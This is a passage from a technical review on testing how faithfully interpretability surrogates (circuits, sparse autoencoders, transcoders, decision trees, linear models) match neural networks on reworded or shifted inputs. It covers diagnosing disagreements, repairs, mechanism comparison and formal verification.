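To find a circuit, their program estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the right answer, averages the estimates over the prompts, and keeps the top 5% of connections. The circuit's score is

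score = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the average lead of the right answer over a wrong one, measured before the model converts its outputs to probabilities. "Empty" means that all the circuit's components are switched off too. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average lead equals the model's, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit.

The table shows how well a Llama circuit found on ordinary sentences about two people performed on other versions of the name task. For each version, the last column gives the score of a circuit found on that version.

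| Version tested | Circuit from ordinary sentences | Circuit from the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two people | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recipient named first | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Giver named first | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Passive voice | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Extra sentence in the middle | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Three people | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" as names | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Putting the sentence in the passive voice barely changed the score, but adding a third person lowered it by more than a third. The passive version swaps the giver and the recipient, although Rai and colleagues state that these stay the same. In their example, "John gave a drink to" Mary becomes "John was given drink by" Mary, and the expected answer is still "Mary".

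Rai and colleagues judged whether a circuit transferred to another version by comparing its score there with the score of the circuit found on that version. They counted a failure only if the transferred circuit scored lower by more than the variation they would expect from resampling the test prompts. The following results cover 136 pairs of versions, each pair tested on one model.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
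|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each pair allows two transfers, one in each direction, and 100 of the 272 transfers (37%) failed. Replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y" caused failures in both directions in all three models. The three versions of the sequence task, which differed in how much earlier text the model needed to match, had no failures.

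Circuits found on harder prompts often transferred better to easier prompts than the reverse. In Llama, the circuit found on sentences about three people scored 0.98 on sentences about two, while the circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.57 on sentences about three. A researcher who studies only the simplest wording may miss components that the model needs for slightly harder sentences.

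One set of prompt versions approximates a transformation that varies in strength. Each prompt lists eight items in eight boxes and then asks what is in one box, so the position of the item asked about can vary from first to last. The table shows the Qwen scores for the circuit found on questions about the first item.

| Position of the item | Circuit for the first item | Circuit for that position |
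|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The score declines slowly up to the seventh item and then collapses at the eighth. A tester who tried only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have missed the collapse. (The text of the study gives the circuit's score on the first item as 0.93, but its table has 0.80. The 0.93 belongs to the circuit for the eighth item.)

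The count of successful transfers may overstate fidelity. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. In Qwen, the fourth item's circuit scores 1.35 on questions about the first item, which is further from 1 than the 0.80 scored by the first item's own circuit. Rai and colleagues count this as a success because they look only for shortfalls. Transfers also succeed easily where a version's own circuit, the basis for comparison, is poor. Because the score is an average over 200 prompts, a circuit can also reach 1 by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others.

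The overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even circuits found on two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, while random circuits of this size would score about 0.03.

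An obvious remedy is to look for a circuit using several wordings at once. Rai and colleagues went further and mixed equal numbers of prompts from two different tasks. In Llama, a circuit found on addition and box questions together scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone. But 15% of its connections were shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit. A circuit found on several wordings might likewise do well on all of them by combining separate mechanisms. This wouldn't hurt its predictions of the model's outputs, but someone who read the circuit as a single procedure would misunderstand how the model works.

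### Sparse replacement parts on unfamiliar text

In published results, an 18-layer replacement model matches the original model on about 50% of prompts, but this average does not show how rewording a prompt affects the match.

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested individual replacement parts on unfamiliar text. Some were single-layer transcoders, and others were sparse autoencoders, which compress the signal at one point in the network into a few active features and then rebuild it. Both learn a dictionary, a list of directions that they add together in different amounts.

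The researchers trained these parts on general text for one layer of GPT-2 Small and one layer of Pythia-1.4B. They then used three other kinds of text: web pages collected after the models' training data ("temporal shift"), company financial filings ("domain shift"), and prompts designed to make language models invent facts ("adversarial shift").

Their explanation for losses of fidelity is that unfamiliar text changes which directions the network uses. To measure this, they found the 64 directions that carried the most of the network's signal on each kind of text and compared them with the dictionary's 64 main directions. Their "faithfulness gap" is

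gap = ‖Π_text − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π is a matrix that projects a signal onto one set of directions, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two sets span the same space and about 11.3 if they have nothing in common. It is easier to read as a percentage overlap, 1 − gap²/128.

The table gives the overlap calculated from the published gaps. The second number in a cell is the change in the model's average next-word prediction error (cross-entropy) when the part's output replaces the original signal.

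| Part | Training text | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70%, 0.028 | 25%, 0.020 | 22%, 0.047 |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41%, 0.028 | 10%, 0.030 | 15%, 0.035 |
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 26% | 26%, 0.019 | 6%, 0.009 | 6%, 0.041 |
| Pythia autoencoder | 23% | 19%, 0.022 | 4%, 0.017 | 5%, 0.025 |

The overlap falls sharply for filings and adversarial prompts but only a little for newer web pages. However, the overlap is a poor predictor of the model's behavior. In three of the four rows, the error changes less for filings than for newer web pages, even though filings have a much lower overlap. The results include no comparable error figures for the training text, so they don't show how much fidelity the parts lost on unfamiliar text.

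The change in error compares accuracy more than it measures fidelity. It depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the model with the replacement part could rank other words quite differently and still have the same average error.

Lim and colleagues also adjusted the dictionaries to suit the new text. Their method rotates a dictionary towards the directions the network uses on that text and then refits it to the network's signals, without changing which features are active. For the GPT-2 transcoder, this cut the change in error from 0.028 to 0.017 on newer web pages, from 0.020 to 0.001 on filings and from 0.047 to 0.001 on adversarial prompts. For the Pythia transcoder, it cut the change by only 3% to 23%.

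In one test on adversarial prompts, rotation alone raised the GPT-2 transcoder's overlap to 100%, but removing the 32 most important features then had a smaller effect on the output. The score for this effect, where higher is better, fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Adding the refitting step raised it to 0.96. This is further evidence that measuring overlap is not a substitute for testing behavior.

The improvement suggests that the training text caused part of the mismatch, as Friedman and colleagues proposed for their compressed transformers. But refitting might also have helped on the original kind of text, and the published comparison doesn't cover that. The researchers tested each dictionary on the same kind of text they refitted it on, so the results also don't show how a refitted dictionary would do on a fourth kind.

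### A linear surrogate at the edges of its data

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a linear surrogate to imitate a small neural network that predicted house prices in California. Both models learned only from homes in the middle 80% of the income range. Eshbaugh then tested them on homes from the lowest and highest 10%.

The fidelity score is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the linear model reproduces:

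fidelity = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E denotes an average and Var the variance. A perfect match scores 1. The table compares this score with each model's typical error (the root mean squared error) against the true prices, in the dataset's units. Two of the surrogate's errors are calculated from the published differences.

| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
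|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The difference between the two models' errors is a poor guide to where the surrogate is most faithful. For low incomes, the errors are closer together than for middle incomes, but the fidelity score is less than half as high. For high incomes, the surrogate predicts prices better than the network, but its fidelity is about the same as for middle incomes. Eshbaugh uses this result to argue that a faithful surrogate doesn't necessarily explain why a network predicts well.

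Eshbaugh says fidelity fell to 0.289 because the network's behavior is far from linear at low incomes. Under the formula, the score could also have fallen because the network's predictions vary less among poorer homes, even if the mean squared difference between the two models stayed the same. For example, a mean squared difference of 0.10 gives a fidelity of 0.65 when the variance is 0.286, but only 0.29 when the variance is 0.141. Reporting the mean squared difference for each income group, or using a fixed tolerance, would show how much the match worsened.

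The homes in the lowest group probably also differ from the rest in age, size and location, so income may not be the cause. Changing only the income in each record would isolate its effect but could produce unrealistic combinations, such as a very low income in a district of large new houses.

### Natural and controlled variation

The studies fall between two approaches. Some took new inputs from the world, while others changed one aspect of a template.

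| Study | New inputs | Variation | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, brackets | New structures and depths | Controlled | Same prediction |
| Friedman and colleagues, code | Other programming languages | Natural | Same prediction |
| uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Random names, objects, years and replacement inputs | Controlled | KL divergence |
| Rai and colleagues | Reworded and harder prompts | Controlled | Average lead of the right answer |
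| Lim and colleagues | Newer, specialised and adversarial text | Mostly natural | Change in error and effect of removing features |
| Eshbaugh | Homes at both ends of the income range | Natural | Share of variation reproduced |

Natural variation better represents the inputs a surrogate will receive in use, but it changes many things at once. Go differs from Java in its reserved words, naming conventions and layout, and any of these could have lowered the agreement. Controlled changes make the cause easier to find. For example, Rai and colleagues' results for box questions point directly to the last position in the list.

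Both approaches show that a good match on familiar inputs is weak evidence of a match on unfamiliar ones. They also show that an input can look very different without affecting the match. Deeper nesting in Java and the passive voice in Llama reduced the match only a little, while adding a third person to the sentence or switching to lower-income homes reduced it a lot. These results would have been hard to predict from the size of the change, so it makes sense to test several families of transformations separately.

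The studies use measures that differ too much for their numbers to be compared. For example, a circuit score of 0.57 and a fidelity of 0.289 do not mean that the circuit is twice as faithful as the linear model. Label disagreement would give a common scale for most of these surrogates, but only Friedman and colleagues use it as a main measure.

None of the studies searched for disagreements the way DFLARE or DiverGet does. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso picked out the worst cases from a large random sample, and the others mainly reported averages. A search aimed at the difference between f and g would probably find more disagreements, as such searches did for compressed networks that looked almost perfect on ordinary tests.

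## Diagnosing a disagreement and judging a clean result

The studies of shifted and reworded inputs measured how often surrogates disagree with their networks, but most could only suggest causes. A tester who has saved the inputs on which the two disagree can investigate further. It makes sense to first rule out the simplest explanations, such as an image corrupted by the transformation or a rounding error, because these are not faults in the surrogate.

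### The order of checks

Suppose a decision tree imitates a network that classifies photographed digits. Both output 7 for one photograph. When the tester rotates the photograph 10 degrees clockwise, the network still outputs 7, but the tree outputs 1.

First, the tester should check that the rotated picture is valid. The rotation may have moved part of the digit out of the frame or left black corners that no camera would produce. A fault like this usually affects every picture made at that setting, so the tester should fix the program and rerun the test instead of deleting one picture.

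The next possibility is numerical noise. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network can therefore give slightly different outputs on another processor or when it handles several inputs at once. To measure this noise, the tester can vary these conditions for the original network and record the largest difference between its outputs. If f and g differ by no more than that, the difference needs no further diagnosis. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TTrace, a tool that applies a similar tolerance to the intermediate values of two versions of a model to separate programming errors from rounding.

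A real disagreement may still matter little if the network scored its top two classes almost equally. These near-ties should still be counted, but inputs where the network's top class led by a wide margin deserve attention first.

The tester then checks whether the disagreement recurs by rotating the same photograph by 8, 9, 11 and 12 degrees and 100 other 7s by 10 degrees. If the models disagree only at 10 degrees and on only one other photograph, their decision boundaries probably differ slightly at that point. If they disagree at every angle from 8 degrees up and on 40 of the other 7s, the cause is systematic. When a search has combined several changes, the tester can remove them one at a time until only those needed to cause the disagreement remain, much as McKeeman's system shortened failing programs.

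The last step is to find which part of the surrogate is responsible for the disagreement. For a tree, the tester compares the paths that the original and rotated photographs take and looks for the first question with a different answer, which is where the change in output began. For a linear model, the tester multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's weight to see which features moved the output most.

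If the surrogate is an edited copy of the network, the tester can put the original parts back one at a time and see when the disagreement disappears. For a circuit, this means replacing the overwritten signals with those the full network produces on the same prompt. A successful restoration narrows the search, but the restored part may only be compensating for an error elsewhere. Sometimes the tester has to restore two parts together.

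Sometimes the network's output changes and the surrogate's doesn't. If the surrogate is a decision tree, the original and transformed photographs may follow the same path through it, because no node in the tree tests for whatever changed the network's output.

### Grouping many failures into a few causes

A test can produce hundreds of disagreements, and sorting them by transformation and strength shows where to look. Suppose the tester makes 12 versions of each of 500 photographs. The models disagree on 8 of the unmodified photographs and on the following numbers of altered ones:

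| Transformation | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticlockwise rotation (5, 10, 15 degrees) | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Clockwise rotation (5, 10, 15 degrees) | 11 | 58 | 121 |
| Blur (1, 2, 3 pixels) | 10 | 14 | 41 |
| Darkening (to 90%, 80%, 70%) | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Three of the 12 settings account for 220 of the 318 disagreements. The other nine each produced close to the 8 disagreements seen on unmodified photographs.

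The tester now traces the tree's paths. In 160 of the 179 disagreements at the two larger clockwise angles, the first question whose answer changes is whether a certain pixel is dark. The top bar of a 7 normally starts at this pixel. Clockwise rotation lifts the left end of the bar off it, and the tree then outputs 1. In 30 of the 41 disagreements under strong blur, the cause is a different question, which tests the gap on the left side of a 3. The blur fills in this gap, so the tree outputs 8.

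Answering two questions therefore explains 190 of the 318 disagreements. The 8 photographs on which the models already disagreed could account for up to 96 more, if the models disagree on all 12 versions of each.

Grouping both directions of rotation together would have hidden the first cause, because the result would have suggested a general weakness on tilted digits. For text, useful groupings include the template, the names and objects in the sentence, and the replacement input. Grouping by replacement input exposed the cause of most of the Python circuit's worst results.

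### Repairing the surrogate

One repair is to retrain the surrogate with the disagreement inputs added to its training data. Each added input should have the label f(T(x)), the network's output on the altered image, not f(x), its output on the original.

*Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of crops can matter when training a small image classifier to imitate a large one. In some runs, the small network learned from random crops while the large network's outputs came from a fixed version of each picture. In others, each network received its own random crop, or both received the same one. Only identical crops consistently gave the best accuracy across four datasets. With 1,020 training pictures of flowers, using outputs from the fixed versions led to a lower training error but worse results on new pictures.

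The researchers also blended pairs of pictures and gave both networks the blend. They argue that even badly distorted pictures are useful for training, because the small network only has to match the large one. The small network eventually reached 82.3% accuracy on a large collection of photographs, compared with 83.0% for the large one, but the study did not measure how often the two agreed.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured agreement between imitating networks and their originals, using more than 4,000 trained models. In their main experiments, the imitating network had the same design and starting weights as the original, so a perfect match was possible in principle, but it often agreed with the original only slightly more than a network trained independently on the same data did.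 Where imitation had a larger effect, agreement rose most on inputs the original got wrong.

The researchers consider this a safety concern because the copy inherits the original's mistakes. For a surrogate it is an advantage, since a faithful surrogate has to reproduce those mistakes. Part of the imbalance may also be unavoidable, because two accurate networks already agree on most inputs the original gets right, which leaves less room for improvement on those inputs.

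Their comparison is also a useful control for interpretable surrogates. A tester can train a second tree on the true labels. If that tree agrees with the network as often as the surrogate does, training the surrogate to imitate the network has not improved its agreement.

Tian and colleagues, who developed the search program DFLARE, tried a different repair. They left the compressed network unchanged and trained a small extra network to correct its output. The extra network takes the compressed network's class probabilities and predicts which label the original network would give. For each pair of models, they trained it on 400 seeds and 400 inputs on which the models disagreed, then tested it on another 100 of each.

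On average, the repair corrected 32.7% of the disagreements but created new ones on 4.2% of the seeds, a net reduction of 28.6%. (The paper's text gives 30.16%, which doesn't match its table.) The best result was a 48.48% reduction for a pruned digit network, with no new disagreements. The method did not work for speech recognition.

These figures make the repair look better than it would be in use, because half of the test inputs were disagreements. Disagreements are rare on ordinary images, so even a low rate of new ones can outweigh the corrections. For example, the 8-bit copy of ResNet-20 disagrees with its original on 62 of 10,000 ordinary test images. The repair corrected 15.0% of disagreements for this pair and created new ones on 0.52% of seeds. At those rates, it would correct about 9 of the 62 disagreements and add about 52, leaving the copy less faithful than before.

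When Tian and colleagues ran DFLARE again on six repaired copies, it still found a disagreement for every seed, although it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries. For an interpretable surrogate, the extra network is also one more thing to explain, and a tree that outputs only a class gives that network very little information.

### When a repair only fits the test

In an extreme case, a tester could attach a list of all known disagreement inputs and the network's outputs for them to the surrogate. The surrogate would then pass the same test perfectly without becoming more faithful on any other input. Retraining can have a similar but milder effect. A new question in the tree may pick out the failing photographs by an accidental detail, and if the tree has a size limit, the new question may displace one that was useful for other inputs.

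Testing on new seeds shows whether the repair works on other photographs with the same kind of change, and testing on a held-out family of transformations shows whether it also works on other kinds. Suppose that after retraining on clockwise rotations, the tree's disagreements fall from 190 to 45 on 1,500 new rotated photographs but rise from 140 to 150 on 1,500 smudged ones. The retraining has improved the tree's fidelity on rotated photographs but not on smudged ones. If the tester then adjusts the tree because of the smudge results, the final test needs a different held-out family.

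### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

A surrogate that passes all these tests may still work differently from the network. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number in that range. One program sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another checks for duplicates, since a list without any must contain all ten numbers. Both programs give the same answer for every possible list, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

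In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used this task to test a method that compares internal signals. They designed six procedures, four based on sorting and two on duplicates, and made 100 small transformers for each procedure that followed it. All the transformers were at least 96% accurate.

The method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a model's signals are closer to those of its own variant or the other model. If the two models follow the same procedure, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. Models that shared a procedure scored highly. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates.

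Sun and Toneva also compared how language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families predict a name. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. In a third test, they used the method to compare how GPT-2 labels parts of speech with how it predicts the next word. The processes seemed most alike when the next item was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, but they had no known answer to check this against.

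The method needs internal signals from both models, so it can compare a network with an edited copy but not with a decision tree. It also requires knowing which components matter for the task. For the name task, Sun and Toneva took these from the published circuits.

Another proposal, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026), compares explanations instead of signals. It tests SHAP and LIME, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. LIME gets its scores from a linear surrogate fitted around a single input. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, kept those with an error within 15% of the best, and checked five relations between the scores and the models' behaviour. The table shows how often each relation failed.

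| Expected relation | House prices: SHAP, LIME | Wine quality: SHAP, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6%, 6% | 26%, 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1%, 2% | 14%, 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76%, 72% | 66%, too few cases |
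| Changing a low-scored feature has little effect | 33%, 30% | 28%, 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51%, 33% | 70%, 69% |

The third row is the most relevant to comparing mechanisms. When two models had different explanations, their behaviour usually didn't differ in the way the explanations implied. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many differences between explanations come from the explanation method rather than the models. All the models they kept were built from decision trees. The neural networks they trained were not accurate enough to qualify, so the results may not apply to neural networks.

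Even the usual scores for how closely a circuit's output matches the model's can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether these scores favour the better of two circuits of equal size. The main score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on 100 prompts. The better circuit was the one that gave the model's answer more often on 100 other prompts, except in the year task, where any later year counted as correct.

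Four automatic search methods found the circuits. The researchers replaced signals with those from another prompt (resampling), with averages over many prompts, or with zeros. The table shows how often the score favoured the worse circuit.

| Replacement signals | Circuits in pretrained language models | Circuits in artificial models with known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 18.0% | 8.7% |
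| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The researchers always used resampling to decide which circuit was better, and this may partly explain why the resampled scores did best. Many of the errors were also small. Under resampling in the pretrained models, the worse circuit's agreement was one or two percentage points lower on average, depending on the search method. With zeros, the gap was nearly 12 points for one method.

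Geng and colleagues think that the replacement signals put circuits in unnatural conditions, which affect some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's original signals. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on new prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows only that a suitable restoration usually exists.

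A tester choosing between circuits should compare how often each matches the network's answer on new prompts, then repeat the comparison with another kind of replacement signal.

### What formal proof can add

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. For a surrogate, the property could be that its output always stays within ε of the network's:

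|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

Verifiers usually work out the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, show why doing this separately for two networks works badly. Suppose f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Then f lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and g lies between −2 and 2. From these ranges alone, the difference could be as large as 4.1. But both functions receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x and never exceeds 0.1. Two established verifiers could not even prove that a network gives the same outputs as an identical copy.

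ReluDiff tracks the difference between matching neurons in two networks to limit how far their outputs can differ. If the limit is too loose, it divides the input region and checks each part. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 49 networks, comparing each with a copy whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the other two verifiers proved more than 413.

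Size was a serious limitation. In one experiment on handwritten digits, every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, and the program had 30 minutes for each of 100 images.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Proved by ReluDiff | Proved by the better of the other verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 47 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 22 | 0 |

By comparison, GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 neurons of this kind, plus attention layers that ReluDiff doesn't handle.

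ReluDiff also requires both networks to have the same structure, though later work relaxes this somewhat. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) limits the difference between a network and a version that replaces its usual non-linear functions with polynomials. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) handles pruned networks by replacing the removed neurons with dummy neurons that output zero.

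SimCert also proves a weaker property, that the outputs stay within ε of each other for at least some share of the region. This lower bound can be very loose. In the paper's one-dimensional example, SimCert proves that the outputs are close for at least 23.6% of inputs, but a direct calculation from the same information gives at least 78%. Random sampling supports a similar claim for any surrogate, but not with certainty.

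Proving that two networks always choose the same class is harder, because pruning nearly always moves the decision boundary a little. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proposes proving agreement only where the original network's confidence exceeds a threshold. This is a sensible goal for surrogates too, since it ignores near-ties. Suppose a verifier has proved that each class score, before conversion to a probability, differs by less than 1 between the models. The labels can then differ only if the network's top score exceeds its next highest by less than 2. Whenever the network is at least 89% confident, that gap is more than 2, so the surrogate must choose the same class.

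For a semantic transformation, the region is the set of pictures that T can produce. Brightness is relatively easy to verify because adding β to every pixel changes the input of each first-layer neuron by β times the sum of its weights, so the verifier has to follow only one variable. Rotation is harder because each new pixel is a blend of neighbouring ones, in proportions that depend on the angle in a complicated way. The verifier needs upper and lower limits for every pixel, and these are tight only over a small range of angles, so it has to prove the full range piece by piece. A successful proof rules out narrow intervals of disagreement that a grid could miss.

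Using a decision tree as the surrogate would simplify a proof for brightness changes. If the tree checks whether a pixel exceeds 106 and the pixel's value is 100, the result changes when β passes 6. The tester can calculate all such points exactly, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum value. The tree's output is constant between these points, so the tester only has to prove that the network keeps the same class on each interval, which is a task for an ordinary single-network verifier.

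In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare several runs of a single network to try to prove that similar inputs always give similar outputs. This property is robustness, not fidelity. They used 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

Even a complete proof applies only to the calculation the verifier analysed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that rounding in the deployed network can make it violate the property that was proved. A tester should still run both models on ordinary inputs in the software that people will use.

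### A template for reporting results

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without the details of the test. The table shows what to report, using the tree and the photographed digits as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 500 photographs drawn at random from those the network receives, none used in training; 8 disagreements before any change |
| Transformations | Rotation, blur and darkening, none used to train the tree |
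| Ranges | 5 to 15 degrees in each direction; blur of 1 to 3 pixels; 90% to 70% of original brightness |
| Search budget | 12 fixed settings per seed, so 6,000 runs of each model; no adaptive search |
| Measure | Different top class, with the network's lead recorded |
| Validity rate | Raters accepted 194 of 200 randomly chosen altered photographs (97%) |
| Disagreement rate | 318 of 6,000 inputs (5.3%), from 1.6% to 24.2% depending on the setting; 164 of 500 seeds with at least one (33%, plus or minus 4 points) |

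If the test finds no disagreements, the last row should instead give the upper limit on the share of similar seeds that would produce one, which is about 0.6% for a sample of 500. The report should also state whether the same test detected a deliberate change to the surrogate and how many rounds of repair came before the final result.
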